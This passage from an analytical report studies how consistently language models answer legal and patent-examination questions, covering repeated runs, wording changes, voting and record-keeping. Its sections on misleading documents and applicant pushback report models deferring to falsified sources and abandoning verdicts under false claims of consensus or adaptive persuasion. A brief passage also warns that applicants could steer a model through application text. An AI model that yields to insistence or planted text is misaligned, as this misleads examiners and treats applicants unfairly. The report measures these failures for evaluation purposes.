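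| | Questions on which it changed sides | How often two runs disagree (possible range) | Agreement with the court, as published | The same, with 500 questions as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1–6% | 52.9% ± 1.0 | 48.5–57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% | 53.9% ± 1.0 | 49.5–58.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5–27% | 46.4% ± 1.0 | 42.1–50.8% |

A model counts as changing sides on a question if even one of its 20 runs gives a different answer, so these rates are much higher than the chance that two runs disagree. If the answers to a question split 19 to 1, two runs picked at random disagree 10 per cent of the time, and if they split evenly, 53 per cent. Applying those extremes to all 500 questions gives the possible ranges in the table. The true figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are probably in the lower half of their ranges, because nearly all the runs agreed on many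 of their unstable questions.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also concluded that GPT-4o and Claude predicted the court's decision slightly better than chance and that Gemini did worse than chance. But their margins of error treat each model's 10,000 runs as independent, although there were only 500 questions. If the question is the unit of analysis, the margin is about 4.4 points instead of 1, or a little less for a model that often changes sides. All three ranges then include 50 per cent, though Gemini's barely does, so the test is weak evidence that any of the models differs from chance. Accuracy near chance is less of a failing than it seems, because the judges had disagreed too and o1 had instructions to make both sides equally strong. Claude was far more stable than GPT-4o but not measurably more accurate.

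The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. Its temperature is fixed at 1, yet its answers switched sides on only 14 of them (28 per cent, plus or minus 12 points). GPT-4o's answers switched sides more often at a temperature of 0, so a buyer cannot compare temperature settings to tell which of two models will be more stable.

### Knowledge, analysis and research

Consistency varied greatly by type of task in a test of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, described in National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025). Each model did each task 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make its answers as consistent as possible. The tasks covered several fields, including intellectual property. Each range runs from the least to the most consistent model.

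| Task | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying the law to new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Finding and citing authorities | 21–75% | Below 26% |

These percentages are not comparable with those from the appeals test, because two answers counted as consistent only if both their reasoning and their conclusion matched, and the article does not explain how it calculated one percentage from 1,000 answers. The article's full title mentions 12,000 tests, which at 1,000 runs per task means at most 12 tasks. The percentages may be precise for those tasks, but they are poor estimates for legal work in general.

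The ranking of the tasks is more believable than the exact numbers. It suggests that a model may judge true-or-false statements about patent law consistently and still produce a different office action on every run.

The article recommends splitting a long request into several short ones, because the simpler tasks got more consistent answers. This is plausible, but the article compared different tasks, so it doesn't show that splitting one task would help. If an examiner divided the lamp's obviousness into five questions and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of getting its usual answer, all five would get their usual answers only 77 per cent of the time.

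Experts can be more consistent with each other than a model is with itself. *From Judgments to Issues*, the study of Italian tax judgments, compared two runs of one model on 50 judgments. The runs agreed on the legal issues with an F1 score of 78 per cent, against 88 per cent for two human annotators. For the legal references within matching issues, the figures were 73 and 97 per cent. On a task like this one, a supplier would have a weak case for defending an unstable model on the grounds that people disagree too. However, two runs of one model are a small sample, and extracting issues from a finished decision takes less judgement than deciding a case.

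Stability may also depend on the language. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found that answers were generally more stable between runs in English than in other languages. The EPO examines applications in English, French and German, so it would need to test stability in all three.

### Newer models on general tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. None of the tasks was legal. There were 165 tasks for a general assistant, involving web browsing and files, and 26 in which an agent dealt with an airline's customers. Each model did every task five times. Following the practice of fields such as aviation and nuclear power, the researchers divided reliability into four dimensions:

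- consistency, which covers the outcome, the steps taken and the cost
- robustness to faults, changed formats and rewording
- predictability, or whether a model's stated confidence is a good guide to its success
- safety, meaning how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm results

Over the two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the others. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency improved little. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of steps each time, but in a different order, which would matter to a patent office that wanted to audit how an agent had searched for prior art.

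Two features of the study may make progress on consistency look slower than it was. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those ran at their suppliers' defaults. Some of the newer models were therefore probably sampled with more randomness than the older ones. The study's outcome consistency score also falls when a model that always failed a task starts to succeed sometimes.

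Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because equally accurate models can be steady or erratic. They accept that a perfect model would not need the separate measurement, since it would always be right and therefore consistent. But current models are far from perfect, and they argue that harder tests will probably keep models short of perfection.

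That last point applies less to a patent office, because its deadline questions will not get harder as models improve. Models could eventually become capable enough to pass the stability test routinely on such questions. They are still far from that level in legal research. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 questions written by legal experts. An answer passed only if it met every requirement and its citations proved accurate. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9 per cent of the questions.

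### Newer models on legal questions

On at least one legal problem, greater model capability already seems to have removed the variation in answers. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger had been injured in a car accident, and the judge had to choose between the law of Kansas, which caps damages, and the law of Nebraska, which does not. The case had eight versions, which differed in the court, the place of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state's law every time. The judges chose correctly 52 per cent of the time, and some older models without extended reasoning did slightly worse.

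A model that is always right is also stable. The case file contained all the relevant law, and the experiment's designers built every version of the problem to have one correct answer. The problem is therefore more like determining the lamp's filing deadline than judging whether the lamp is obvious.

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of repeating a request. They asked whether each of 30 contracts supported a given statement, contradicted it or did not mention it, and sent the identical request 12 times.

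| | Same answer all 12 times | Same wrong answer all 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 2 |

A model with a perfect stability score on 30 contracts could still be unstable on up to about 10 per cent of similar questions. Even so, the bigger problem for Gemini and Claude here was that they consistently repeated wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra only with slightly varied requests. It gave the same answer throughout for 28 of the 30 contracts, and six of those 28 answers were wrong.

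Few figures show how consistently models answer the same patent question when asked repeatedly, and the stability test by Khera and colleagues included only one patent question. In *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) had one model decide each of 100 American patent appeals 14 times. But they gave it a different examiner profile each time, varying characteristics such as strictness and seniority, so their results do not measure stability. With the most lenient type of profile, the model favoured the applicant, outright or after amendment, in 99.5 per cent of decisions, compared with 7 per cent with the strictest. Decisions differed most between profiles on obviousness.

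In 99 of the 100 cases, at least one of the 14 decisions on the appeal matched the appeal board's actual result. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because one type of profile favoured nearly every applicant and another rejected nearly all of them, so together they would have covered almost any result.

### Whether variation on an open question is a fault

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked a legal expert to read pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured opposite parties. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary". The model concluded in some runs that it was and in others that it was not, and the legal standard is vague enough to allow either. It is hard to call the difference an error if both answers are defensible.

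People who decide cases use the same freedom. Posner and Saran point out that when the law sets a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the textbook answer may be exercising discretion that the standard allows. Variation can also be useful. An examiner who sees the lamp called obvious in one draft and inventive in another learns that the question is close, which a single confident draft would have hidden.

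The argument against using an unstable model is that an applicant's result would depend on chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a hard custody case by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench. Presumably either parent could lawfully have won, so the fault was in his method. Unlike a coin, a model gives reasons, but it would also give reasons if another run reached the opposite result.

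The National Law Review article argues that a model's inconsistency differs in kind from a human's, because human inconsistency follows patterns, such as a judge's politics, while a model's is noise with no visible trigger. An attorney can learn that an examiner is strict and prepare for it, but can't prepare for noise. Some people think randomness is at least no worse than human inconsistency, and noise does give every applicant with the same file the same odds, which a biased examiner does not.

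If a model's answers vary because the legal question is close, different models should vary on the same questions. In the appeals test, all three models were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11 or 12 expected if their instability were unrelated. But the correlations between the models' stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Close questions therefore seem to explain a little of the variation, but most of it was specific to each model. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, notes that repetition alone cannot separate an ambiguous case from an unstable model, because both produce the same pattern. To tell them apart, a patent office would need another source of comparison, such as several examiners' opinions on the same file.

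Switching to a more stable model may only replace random variation with a consistent leaning. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Each was highly consistent, so the advice depended almost entirely on which model the client used. A stable model could lean the same way on every close question of obviousness, which would treat applicants equally but affect far more of them than occasional random variation would.

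When a legal question is open, a tester should not count a changed answer against the model's accuracy, but the change is still a fault in any procedure that lets one run settle the outcome. The office can partly remedy this by deciding in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt, a legal choice it should not leave to the model. Jang and colleagues show how much such a choice can matter. The strict profiles in their study included an instruction to resolve uncertain evidence towards rejection, and raising strictness alone from the neutral setting cut favourable decisions from 41.6 to 8.0 per cent. American law requires the evidence to favour a rejection, so an evenly balanced case should arguably go to the applicant. An office that accepts this can write it into the prompt for every file.

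### Where the variation comes from

**Sampling.** The simplest cause of variation is the deliberate randomness that the temperature controls. Even a low temperature still leaves some variation when a choice is close. In the earlier example of a 60 to 40 split between "obvious" and "inventive", a temperature of 0.3 makes the split 79 to 21, and 0.1 makes it 98 to 2. A long answer involves hundreds of such choices, and a single different word near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

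A temperature of 0 removes this cause. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generator, instead makes the program repeat the same random choices. The answer is then repeatable but still as arbitrary, since another seed might have produced the opposite answer.

Lowering the temperature has drawbacks besides the stable errors described earlier. In the examination study, settings of 0.1 and below made answers almost perfectly repeatable but sometimes less accurate, and Khera and colleagues found that the two strongest of their four models did best at 0.3. That result comes from one question, which is too little evidence to recommend 0.3 to anyone else. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a model can also become more consistent across repeated runs while its answers depend more on how the question is worded. An office that chooses a reasoning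 model may not be able to adjust the temperature at all.

**The order of arithmetic.** All three models in the appeals test still changed sides at a temperature of 0. The suppliers do not publish how they run the models, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only suggest explanations. A leading one is rounding in the models' arithmetic.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

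A language model does a vast number of additions for each word, and the processor splits them into parts that it handles at the same time. Combining the parts in a different order very slightly changes the probabilities of the possible next words. Usually this doesn't affect the answer. But if "Monday" and "Saturday" are almost equally likely, the change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer follows from whichever word the model picks.

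This explanation fits research on decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and report a probability instead of writing text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model called Jev graded the same chemistry answers five times. It changed its verdict at least once on about 3 per cent of the items, and its average probability on each of those items was within 0.1 of an even split. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five decision models made the same choice every time on 50 repeated questions, though some of the underlying probabilities moved slightly. Neither result proves that rounding was the cause. A model that writes a long analysis before it answers has many more near-ties where a small difference could matter.

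**Server load and batching.** A commercial service saves money by processing requests that arrive at about the same time together in a batch. The software may divide up the arithmetic differently for a large batch than for a small one, so the rounding in the answer about the engineer's lamp can depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Rabanser and colleagues list this among the reasons answers vary at a temperature of 0.

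Deterministic inference software keeps the order of the arithmetic the same regardless of batch size. With a temperature of 0 or a fixed seed, it should produce identical text every time on the same machine. It is usually slower because it can't always divide the work in the fastest way. The office also has to run the model itself or find a supplier that offers the software, which may rule out the models that scored best for accuracy.

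**Hardware and numerical precision.** Different types of processor can do the arithmetic in different orders, so identical requests may get different answers if a cloud service sends them to different machines. Suppliers can also store numbers less precisely to save memory. A common shorter format, bfloat16, takes half the space of a standard 32-bit number but keeps only two or three significant digits instead of about seven. Changing the format can make the model consistently wrong on a question it always got right before. An office can require a particular processor type and number format in its contract, but it will probably pay more and will have fewer backup machines.

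**Silent version changes.** Suppliers often offer a general model name that always leads to the latest version. The study of Jev as a grader used such a name, "jev-latest", and its main runs did not record which version had answered. The researchers then ran the stability test described above on the same day, and all 2,250 requests went to one version. Verdicts still changed, so fixing the version does not make runs identical. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), another study of models as graders, makes the same point in its title.

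A fixed version is still worth having, because otherwise an office may approve one model in March and be using another in April. The drawbacks are that the office misses later improvements and has to repeat its tests when the supplier withdraws the version. The office should also ask whether the supplier can change other parts of the system, such as hidden instructions or the legal texts the model searches.

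| Cause | Temperature of 0 | Deterministic inference software | Fixed model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Removes it | Removes it only with a fixed seed | No effect |
| Order of arithmetic | No effect | Removes it on the same type of machine | No effect |
| Server load and batching | No effect | Removes it | No effect |
| Hardware and precision | No effect | Usually no effect | Helps only if the supplier fixes these too |
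| Change of version | No effect | No effect | Removes it |
| Main costs | More stable errors, sometimes lower accuracy | Slower answers, narrower choice of models | No improvements, new tests when the version is withdrawn |

### One model on two platforms

In the examination study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 on Amazon's cloud service and 0.55 on the researchers' own server. The platform may not explain this difference, because the prompts also differed. The cloud version received ten questions in one prompt of about 1,700 tokens (words or fragments of words), while the local version received one question per prompt, at about 420 tokens each.

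The researchers attribute the gap mainly to how the two platforms store intermediate results, and suggest that earlier parts of a long prompt can drop out of memory. This explanation is doubtful because they also estimate that Amazon's service can hold more than 6,000 tokens, well above the 1,700 it received, and that it retains text for longer than the local set-up, which nevertheless scored higher.

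The gap may be due to chance, which could easily produce a difference of five or six points with 480 statements on each platform. The model also ran at a temperature of 1, so a second test on the same platform might have given a different score.

A tester would isolate the platform's effect by sending the same prompts to both platforms several times, with the same settings. The platform matters if answers differ more often between the two platforms than between repeated runs on the same platform.

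## Testing whether irrelevant changes alter the answer

A model can give the same answer on every run and then, just as consistently, give the opposite answer when someone rewords the question. Suppose a model gives "obvious" a probability of 60 per cent under one wording of the obviousness question about the bicycle lamp and 45 per cent under another. The difference in how often it answers "obvious" is 15 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and 29 points at 0.5. At zero, the model always answers "obvious" to the first wording and "inventive" to the second. Setting the temperature to zero therefore increases the effect of the wording, but a stability test on either wording would still give the model a perfect score.

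An office can give every examiner the same prompt so that they all phrase the question the same way, but the claims and descriptions that applicants write will still vary in wording. The office therefore has to test robustness, the degree to which an answer stays the same under legally irrelevant changes. Rabanser and colleagues also score rewording separately from repetition.

### Editing a decided case

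The tester takes a file whose correct outcome is known and makes edited copies, some with changes that should affect the outcome and some with changes that should not.

| Edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Reword the question | No |
| Put the documents in a different order | No |
| Change the names of the applicant and attorney | No |
| Ask the question in one prompt with nine others | No |
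| Translate the file from German into English | No |
| Move the priority date past the publication of a document that discloses the whole claim | Yes, from novel to not novel |
| Add a feature to the claim that no document discloses | Yes, from not novel to novel |

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this double test to Chinese criminal law. A defendant's wealth should not affect which provisions apply, but whether the defendant acted intentionally or negligently should.

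Each edit has to change one thing and leave the file consistent. *PROSE* (2026), which creates pairs of guilty and innocent versions of criminal cases, replaces any sentence that contradicts the new fact instead of keeping both, and patent tests should do the same. If a tester changes the priority date on the application form but leaves the old date in the description, a wrong answer can't be attributed to the model because the file contradicts itself.

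Rewording is riskier in patents than in most texts. A claim to a lamp "comprising" three parts also covers a lamp with a fourth, but a claim to a lamp "consisting of" three parts normally doesn't. The tester should reword the question and leave the claim alone, unless a patent attorney confirms that the reworded claim covers the same things. Translations need the same review. In the yarn-spinning dispute, the patent owner's argument depended on the difference between *überprüfen* and *überwachen*, which a translator would have erased by using "check" for both.

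Automated rewording does not remove the need for this work. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran about 561,000 tests of this general kind on three models and found that false alarms were still a major problem. *LGMT* (2026) used the rules of formal logic to rewrite reasoning problems, and an audit of a sample suggested that this produced few false alarms, but the method can't be used to rewrite a torch patent.

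### One novelty question in four variants

Suppose an EPO examiner asks whether the engineer's claim is novel over the magazine article, which was published on 12 June 2025 and describes a lamp with every feature of the claim. The claim is novel, because her German application of 7 March 2025 describes the same lamp in full and gives the claim that earlier date.

| Version | Edit | Correct answer |
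|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Novel |
| Variant 1 | The question becomes a statement to mark true or false: "The article deprives the claim of novelty" | Novel (the statement is false) |
| Variant 2 | The article comes first in the file, and the magazine has another name | Novel |
| Variant 3 | The German application dates from 7 July 2025 | Not novel |
| Variant 4 | The German application does not mention a motion sensor | Not novel |

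In variant 4, the German application no longer supports her priority claim, so the relevant date is her EPO filing date, 9 March 2026, and the article counts as prior art.

These variants test known weaknesses. The patent professionals who graded answers for Khera and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes seemed to accept as fact a statement it was supposed to judge, which could cause errors on variant 1. GPT-4o applied the concept of novelty in a few simple examples but failed when it had to use dates to work out which document came first, as in variant 3.

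The tester then calculates two scores. The first is the share of irrelevant changes that leave the answer the same. The second should be the share of material changes for which the model answers both the original and the variant correctly, as with the paired cases on old and new law.

| | Irrelevant changes | Material changes | Accuracy on all five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "novel" | 100% | 0% | 60% |
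| Always "not novel" | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Reads the dates but not the German application | 100% | 50% | 80% |

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on irrelevant changes, so that score means little by itself. The tester should also run each version several times. If two runs on the same wording disagree 5 per cent of the time and two runs on different wordings disagree 12 per cent of the time, the change in wording accounts for only about 7 percentage points of the disagreement.

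### How much the wording matters

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. The study gave fifteen models 138 insurance scenarios and asked whether the policy covered the loss, based on how ordinary English speakers would understand a word in the policy. In one scenario, the policy covers car accessories and an accident damages a GPS device. The researchers asked about each scenario in nine ways, for example by offering "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", asking whether the person was *not* covered, or asking whether the model disagreed with a statement.

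The models gave the same judgement on all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, and tossing a coin for every answer would produce about 8. Unanimity across nine wordings is a harsh standard, though. GPT-4, the strongest model, was unanimous on only five of the 138 scenarios but gave the same judgement on at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of them. Its mode agreement, the average share of wordings that received the most common judgement, was 0.82, compared with 0.64 for a coin.

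Some of the weaker models seem to have responded only to the form of the question. On the basic wording, three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios. For one of them, a version of the smallest Llama model in the study, the answers split five to four across the wordings on 129 scenarios. A model that always said "yes" and always picked option A would produce the same split, because "yes" means "covered" in some wordings and "not covered" in others.

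These failure rates are a poor guide to current models. Most of the fifteen models had received little training beyond predicting text, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Purushothama and colleagues mention a follow-up study in which GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it used reasoning, though its judgements still did not match people's well. They also warn of "prompt shopping", or rewording a question until the model gives the desired answer. A busy examiner could do this without noticing, so an office should keep every prompt in the file, including those whose answers the examiner discarded.

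Khera and colleagues tested a patent examination question with and without the added sentence "Please answer the question with justifications!", using the same question and four models as in their stability test. The extra sentence raised accuracy from 0.45 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.55 to 0.65 for Mistral 7B. It made little or no difference to the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, though Sonnet's explanations became more concise.

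Across all the examination papers, the sentence asking for reasons raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's service only from 0.48 to 0.50, which is about ten more correct statements out of 480 and no better than guessing. These wider results do not support the researchers' conclusion that asking for reasons can often close most of the gap between small and large models.

Dividing a question into parts had larger effects in the novelty tests by Knappich and colleagues. When the models judged a claim feature by feature instead of in one step, the share of claims called novel rose from 69 to 88 per cent for Qwen3-30B but fell from 51 to 30 per cent for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. An office that changes models should therefore test its prompts again, since the same prompt may affect the new model's leniency differently.

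Chen and colleagues also measured whether models respond to material facts. They wrote pairs of short criminal cases in which an added fact, such as the suspect's surrender to the police, could make another provision apply. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 on changes that should have altered which provisions applied. The score was 0.84 for a system in which GPT-5.2 extracted the facts and a logic program checked each legal condition. A patent office could try this approach on deadlines and perhaps on novelty. It is less suited to obviousness because the system cannot yet handle open-textured standards.

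### Misleading documents and claims of authority

A model has to rely on the documents in the file, which is a problem when one of them is wrong. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for instance by repealing it. Models answered the questions without documents, with the correct documents, and with copies in which dates, scope or the relationship between the acts had been altered to suggest a wrong answer. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that looked misleading.

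| | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The two larger models scored below that with the altered documents, which means they got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly from memory. Altering only a fifth of the material caused much of the drop in accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 88 per cent with correct documents to 36 per cent at that level of alteration.

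Molfetta and colleagues see this as excessive deference to authority that gets worse as models grow. Another explanation is that larger models read the documents more accurately, including the false parts. A lawyer given a convincingly altered statute might make the same mistakes, but the study did not test lawyers. Either way, an office should supply legal texts from its own checked database, because a model is unlikely to detect an error in them. An outdated rule in that database could have the same effect as a false one, adding to the models' existing tendency to apply the law of the wrong date.

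Superficial format changes did much less harm. On three sets of legal examination questions, relabelling the options, always putting the correct answer last or asking for the incorrect answers changed the average scores of Gemini and GPT-OSS 120B by about six points at most.

A tester can make the false authority more realistic by putting it in the applicant's letter. Suppose the article about the lamp appeared before the priority date, and the engineer's attorney writes that European law disregards anything published in the year before filing. European law has no such general rule. If the correct provision is also in the prompt, the letter should not change the answer. Applicants write much of what the model reads, so an office should also have security specialists check whether applicants could deliberately steer the model's answers through the text of an application.

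### Applicants' replies

An applicant who receives an objection will usually argue against it, and an examiner may then ask the model to reconsider. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how often nine models changed their verdicts under pushback. The 14 tasks included judging whether a text was toxic and whether an AI had written it, but none was legal. The researchers deliberately chose borderline items.

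| What happened after the first verdict | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Repetition, random characters added to the prompt, or two arguments swapped | 2–9%, depending on the model |
| Mild doubt, repeated for ten turns | 10–45%, depending on the task |
| A false claim that other reviewers disagreed, repeated for ten turns | 19–71%, depending on the task |
| Ten turns with another model that adapted its arguments | 62–91%, depending on the task |

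Few applicants argue for ten rounds, so the effect of a single challenge is more relevant to patent examination. One expression of mild doubt changed 14 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts, and one false claim of consensus changed 32 per cent. A model's stability on repeated questions did not predict how it would respond to this pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest of the nine models under trivial changes, changing 2 per cent of its verdicts, but it changed 44 per cent under sustained pushback.

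On tasks with reference answers, 56 to 63 per cent of the verdict changes under scripted pushback were for the worse, as were 70 per cent of those with the adaptive persuader. If a model starts with 80 of 100 verdicts right and changes some at random, about 80 per cent of the changes will be for the worse, so these figures don't show that the models were especially likely to abandon correct verdicts. The pushback still lowered overall accuracy. Verdicts would probably change less often on ordinary cases. In an unfiltered sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, although the adaptive persuader was as effective as before. The study did not compare the models with people, so it cannot show whether examiners would resist pushback better.

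A patent examiner has to consider the applicant's arguments, and some of them are right. A model should therefore change its answer when the applicant makes a good argument, but not when the applicant merely insists. A model that never changed its answer would be just as bad as one that gave in to insistence. A tester can measure how the model responds in both cases.

Suppose the model has objected that the lamp is not novel over the magazine article because the German application does not mention a motion sensor. In fact, a drawing on page 3 shows one, clearly labelled. The tester writes three replies of similar length and tone:

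| Reply | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Points to the sensor in the drawing on page 3 | Withdraw the objection |
| Insists that the priority date is valid and says that two other attorneys agree | Look at the German application again and withdraw the objection only because of the drawing |
| Points to page 3, in a version of the file where the drawing shows only a switch | Maintain the objection |

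Counting changed answers is not enough, as the middle reply shows. The model's original objection was wrong, so withdrawing it is correct, but a model that withdraws it because two attorneys agree would also withdraw a correct objection when they are mistaken. To check for this, the tester can send the same insistent reply with the version of the file that shows only a switch. If the model withdraws the objection in that version, the insistence changed its answer.

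Questions of obviousness often have no settled answer to test the model against. The tester can ask experienced examiners to sort real replies from applicants into those that add a relevant fact or argument and those that only repeat the applicant's position. The tester then compares how often the model changes its conclusion after each kind. If it does so after 30 per cent of the substantial replies and 28 per cent of the empty ones, it is probably responding to the fact that the applicant objected rather than to the content of the reply.

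## Voting across runs and referring cases to an examiner

If a model answers the same question differently on different runs, a patent office can run it several times and take the most common answer. It can also have an examiner decide the question when the answers differ. Both methods help with errors that occur on only some runs, but not with errors the model makes every time.

### What a majority vote can repair

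The erratic model described earlier has an 85 per cent chance of being right on any question. Its majority answer over five runs is right if at least three of the runs are right, and the chance of that is

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² ≈ 0.97.

The steady model gets the same 15 questions in 100 wrong on every run, so its accuracy stays at 85 per cent however many runs the office includes in the vote.

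Voting can therefore make an unstable model more accurate than a stable one that does better on a single run. Suppose a third model gives the same answer on every run and gets 90 questions in 100 right. The erratic model gets fewer right on a single run, but 97 in 100 when the majority answer from five runs is used. The office pays for the extra runs, though it can stop as soon as three agree, which takes about three and a half runs on average.

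Voting makes matters worse on any true-or-false question that the model gets wrong more often than right.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 21 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A real model's questions usually fall into several of these rows. Suppose a model always gets 70 questions in 100 right, has a 60 per cent chance of getting each of another 20 right, and has a 30 per cent chance on each of the last 10. Its accuracy on one run is again 85 per cent. Voting over five runs gains it, on average, between one and two correct answers in the second group and loses it between one and two in the third, so it still scores about 85 per cent. An office can't predict the benefit of voting from accuracy alone, so it has to test voting on questions with reference answers.

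On a question of judgement, voting only makes the model's more common answer come up more often. If 60 per cent of runs call the bicycle lamp obvious, a majority of five runs will do so 68 per cent of the time. The engineer's result then depends a little less on chance, but the more common answer is not necessarily the better one.

The office also has to decide what to vote on. For example, the lamp might be obvious only if a skilled person would have both looked at torches and dimmed the lamp despite the danger at junctions.

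| | Would have looked at torches | Would have dimmed the lamp | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Obvious |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | Inventive |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | Inventive |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Inventive |

A vote on the conclusion favours the engineer, but a vote on each issue leads to a finding that the lamp is obvious. The office should decide whether to vote on the conclusion or on each issue before it sees any answers. It should also take the reasons from a single run, because reasons assembled from several runs may not support the conclusion.

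### Voting on real tests

Voting has improved the strongest models very little. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, which covers logic and reading but not law. Taking the majority answer from five runs raised accuracy by less than two percentage points for every large model. Two small models gained four or five points, but for one of them, voting corrected 98 answers and made 58 correct ones wrong.

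Ku calls the large models' gains from voting negligible. That seems too dismissive, since GPT-5 went from 97.3 per cent on a single run to 99.0 per cent with voting, which removed 18 of its 28 errors. But GPT-5 scored 98.8 per cent on another single run, so the run Ku compared with the vote may just have been a poor one.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear gain from voting on contract questions. Taking the majority of three identical requests tripled the cost and changed the accuracy of four models by less than half a point in either direction. On 93 further contracts, where the three requests differed slightly in layout, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.4.

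Giving more weight to confident runs doesn't seem to help either. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing so on eight models and five sets of questions, mostly mathematics and science. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time.

### The answers that lost the vote

Suppose the model classifies the lamp as obvious in three runs and inventive in two, and the examiner refuses the claim using a draft from the majority. The engineer may not be entitled to see the two drafts from the minority. Under the EPO's guidelines she must be able to comment on whatever the decision is based on, and it is not based on those drafts. If the office had to disclose every discarded run, applicants might also spend their replies arguing about the vote count, which is not evidence about the lamp.

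The better argument for disclosure is that a discarded draft may contain a reason to doubt the refusal. If the draft cites a passage that teaches away from dimming, the examiner now knows of such a reason and should address it, even though the draft was discarded. The office could reasonably owe the applicant that passage and a response to it without having to disclose the draft.

The case for keeping every answer on record is stronger, because nobody can review a vote without them. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman's *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* describes what happens when answers are not kept. In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom published an opinion that discussed asking chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". ChatGPT's answer suggested that it might be, and Google's Bard was more equivocal. Google had replaced Bard with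 Gemini three months before the opinion came out. In March 2025 the researchers put the question ten times each to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. GPT-4 said or leaned towards yes every time, and Gemini leaned towards no every time. A vote among either model's ten answers would have been unanimous, but the two models would have reached opposite results. Newsom recorded only one answer from Bard, so no one can now tell whether it was typical.

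For each question put to a vote, the file should therefore contain:

- the exact prompt and the documents supplied with it
- the model version, settings and date
- the number of runs and the counting rule, both fixed in advance
- every answer, including those that lost
- the examiner's own conclusion and reasons

Fixing the number of runs in advance matters because an examiner could otherwise keep running the model until the preferred answer had a majority.

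### Deciding which cases to refer

Referral means sending a case to a human examiner because the model's answers are in doubt. Patent examiners already make the final decision in every case, so in a referred case they decide the question from scratch instead of checking a draft. An office can refer cases based on disagreement between runs, low stated confidence, or both.

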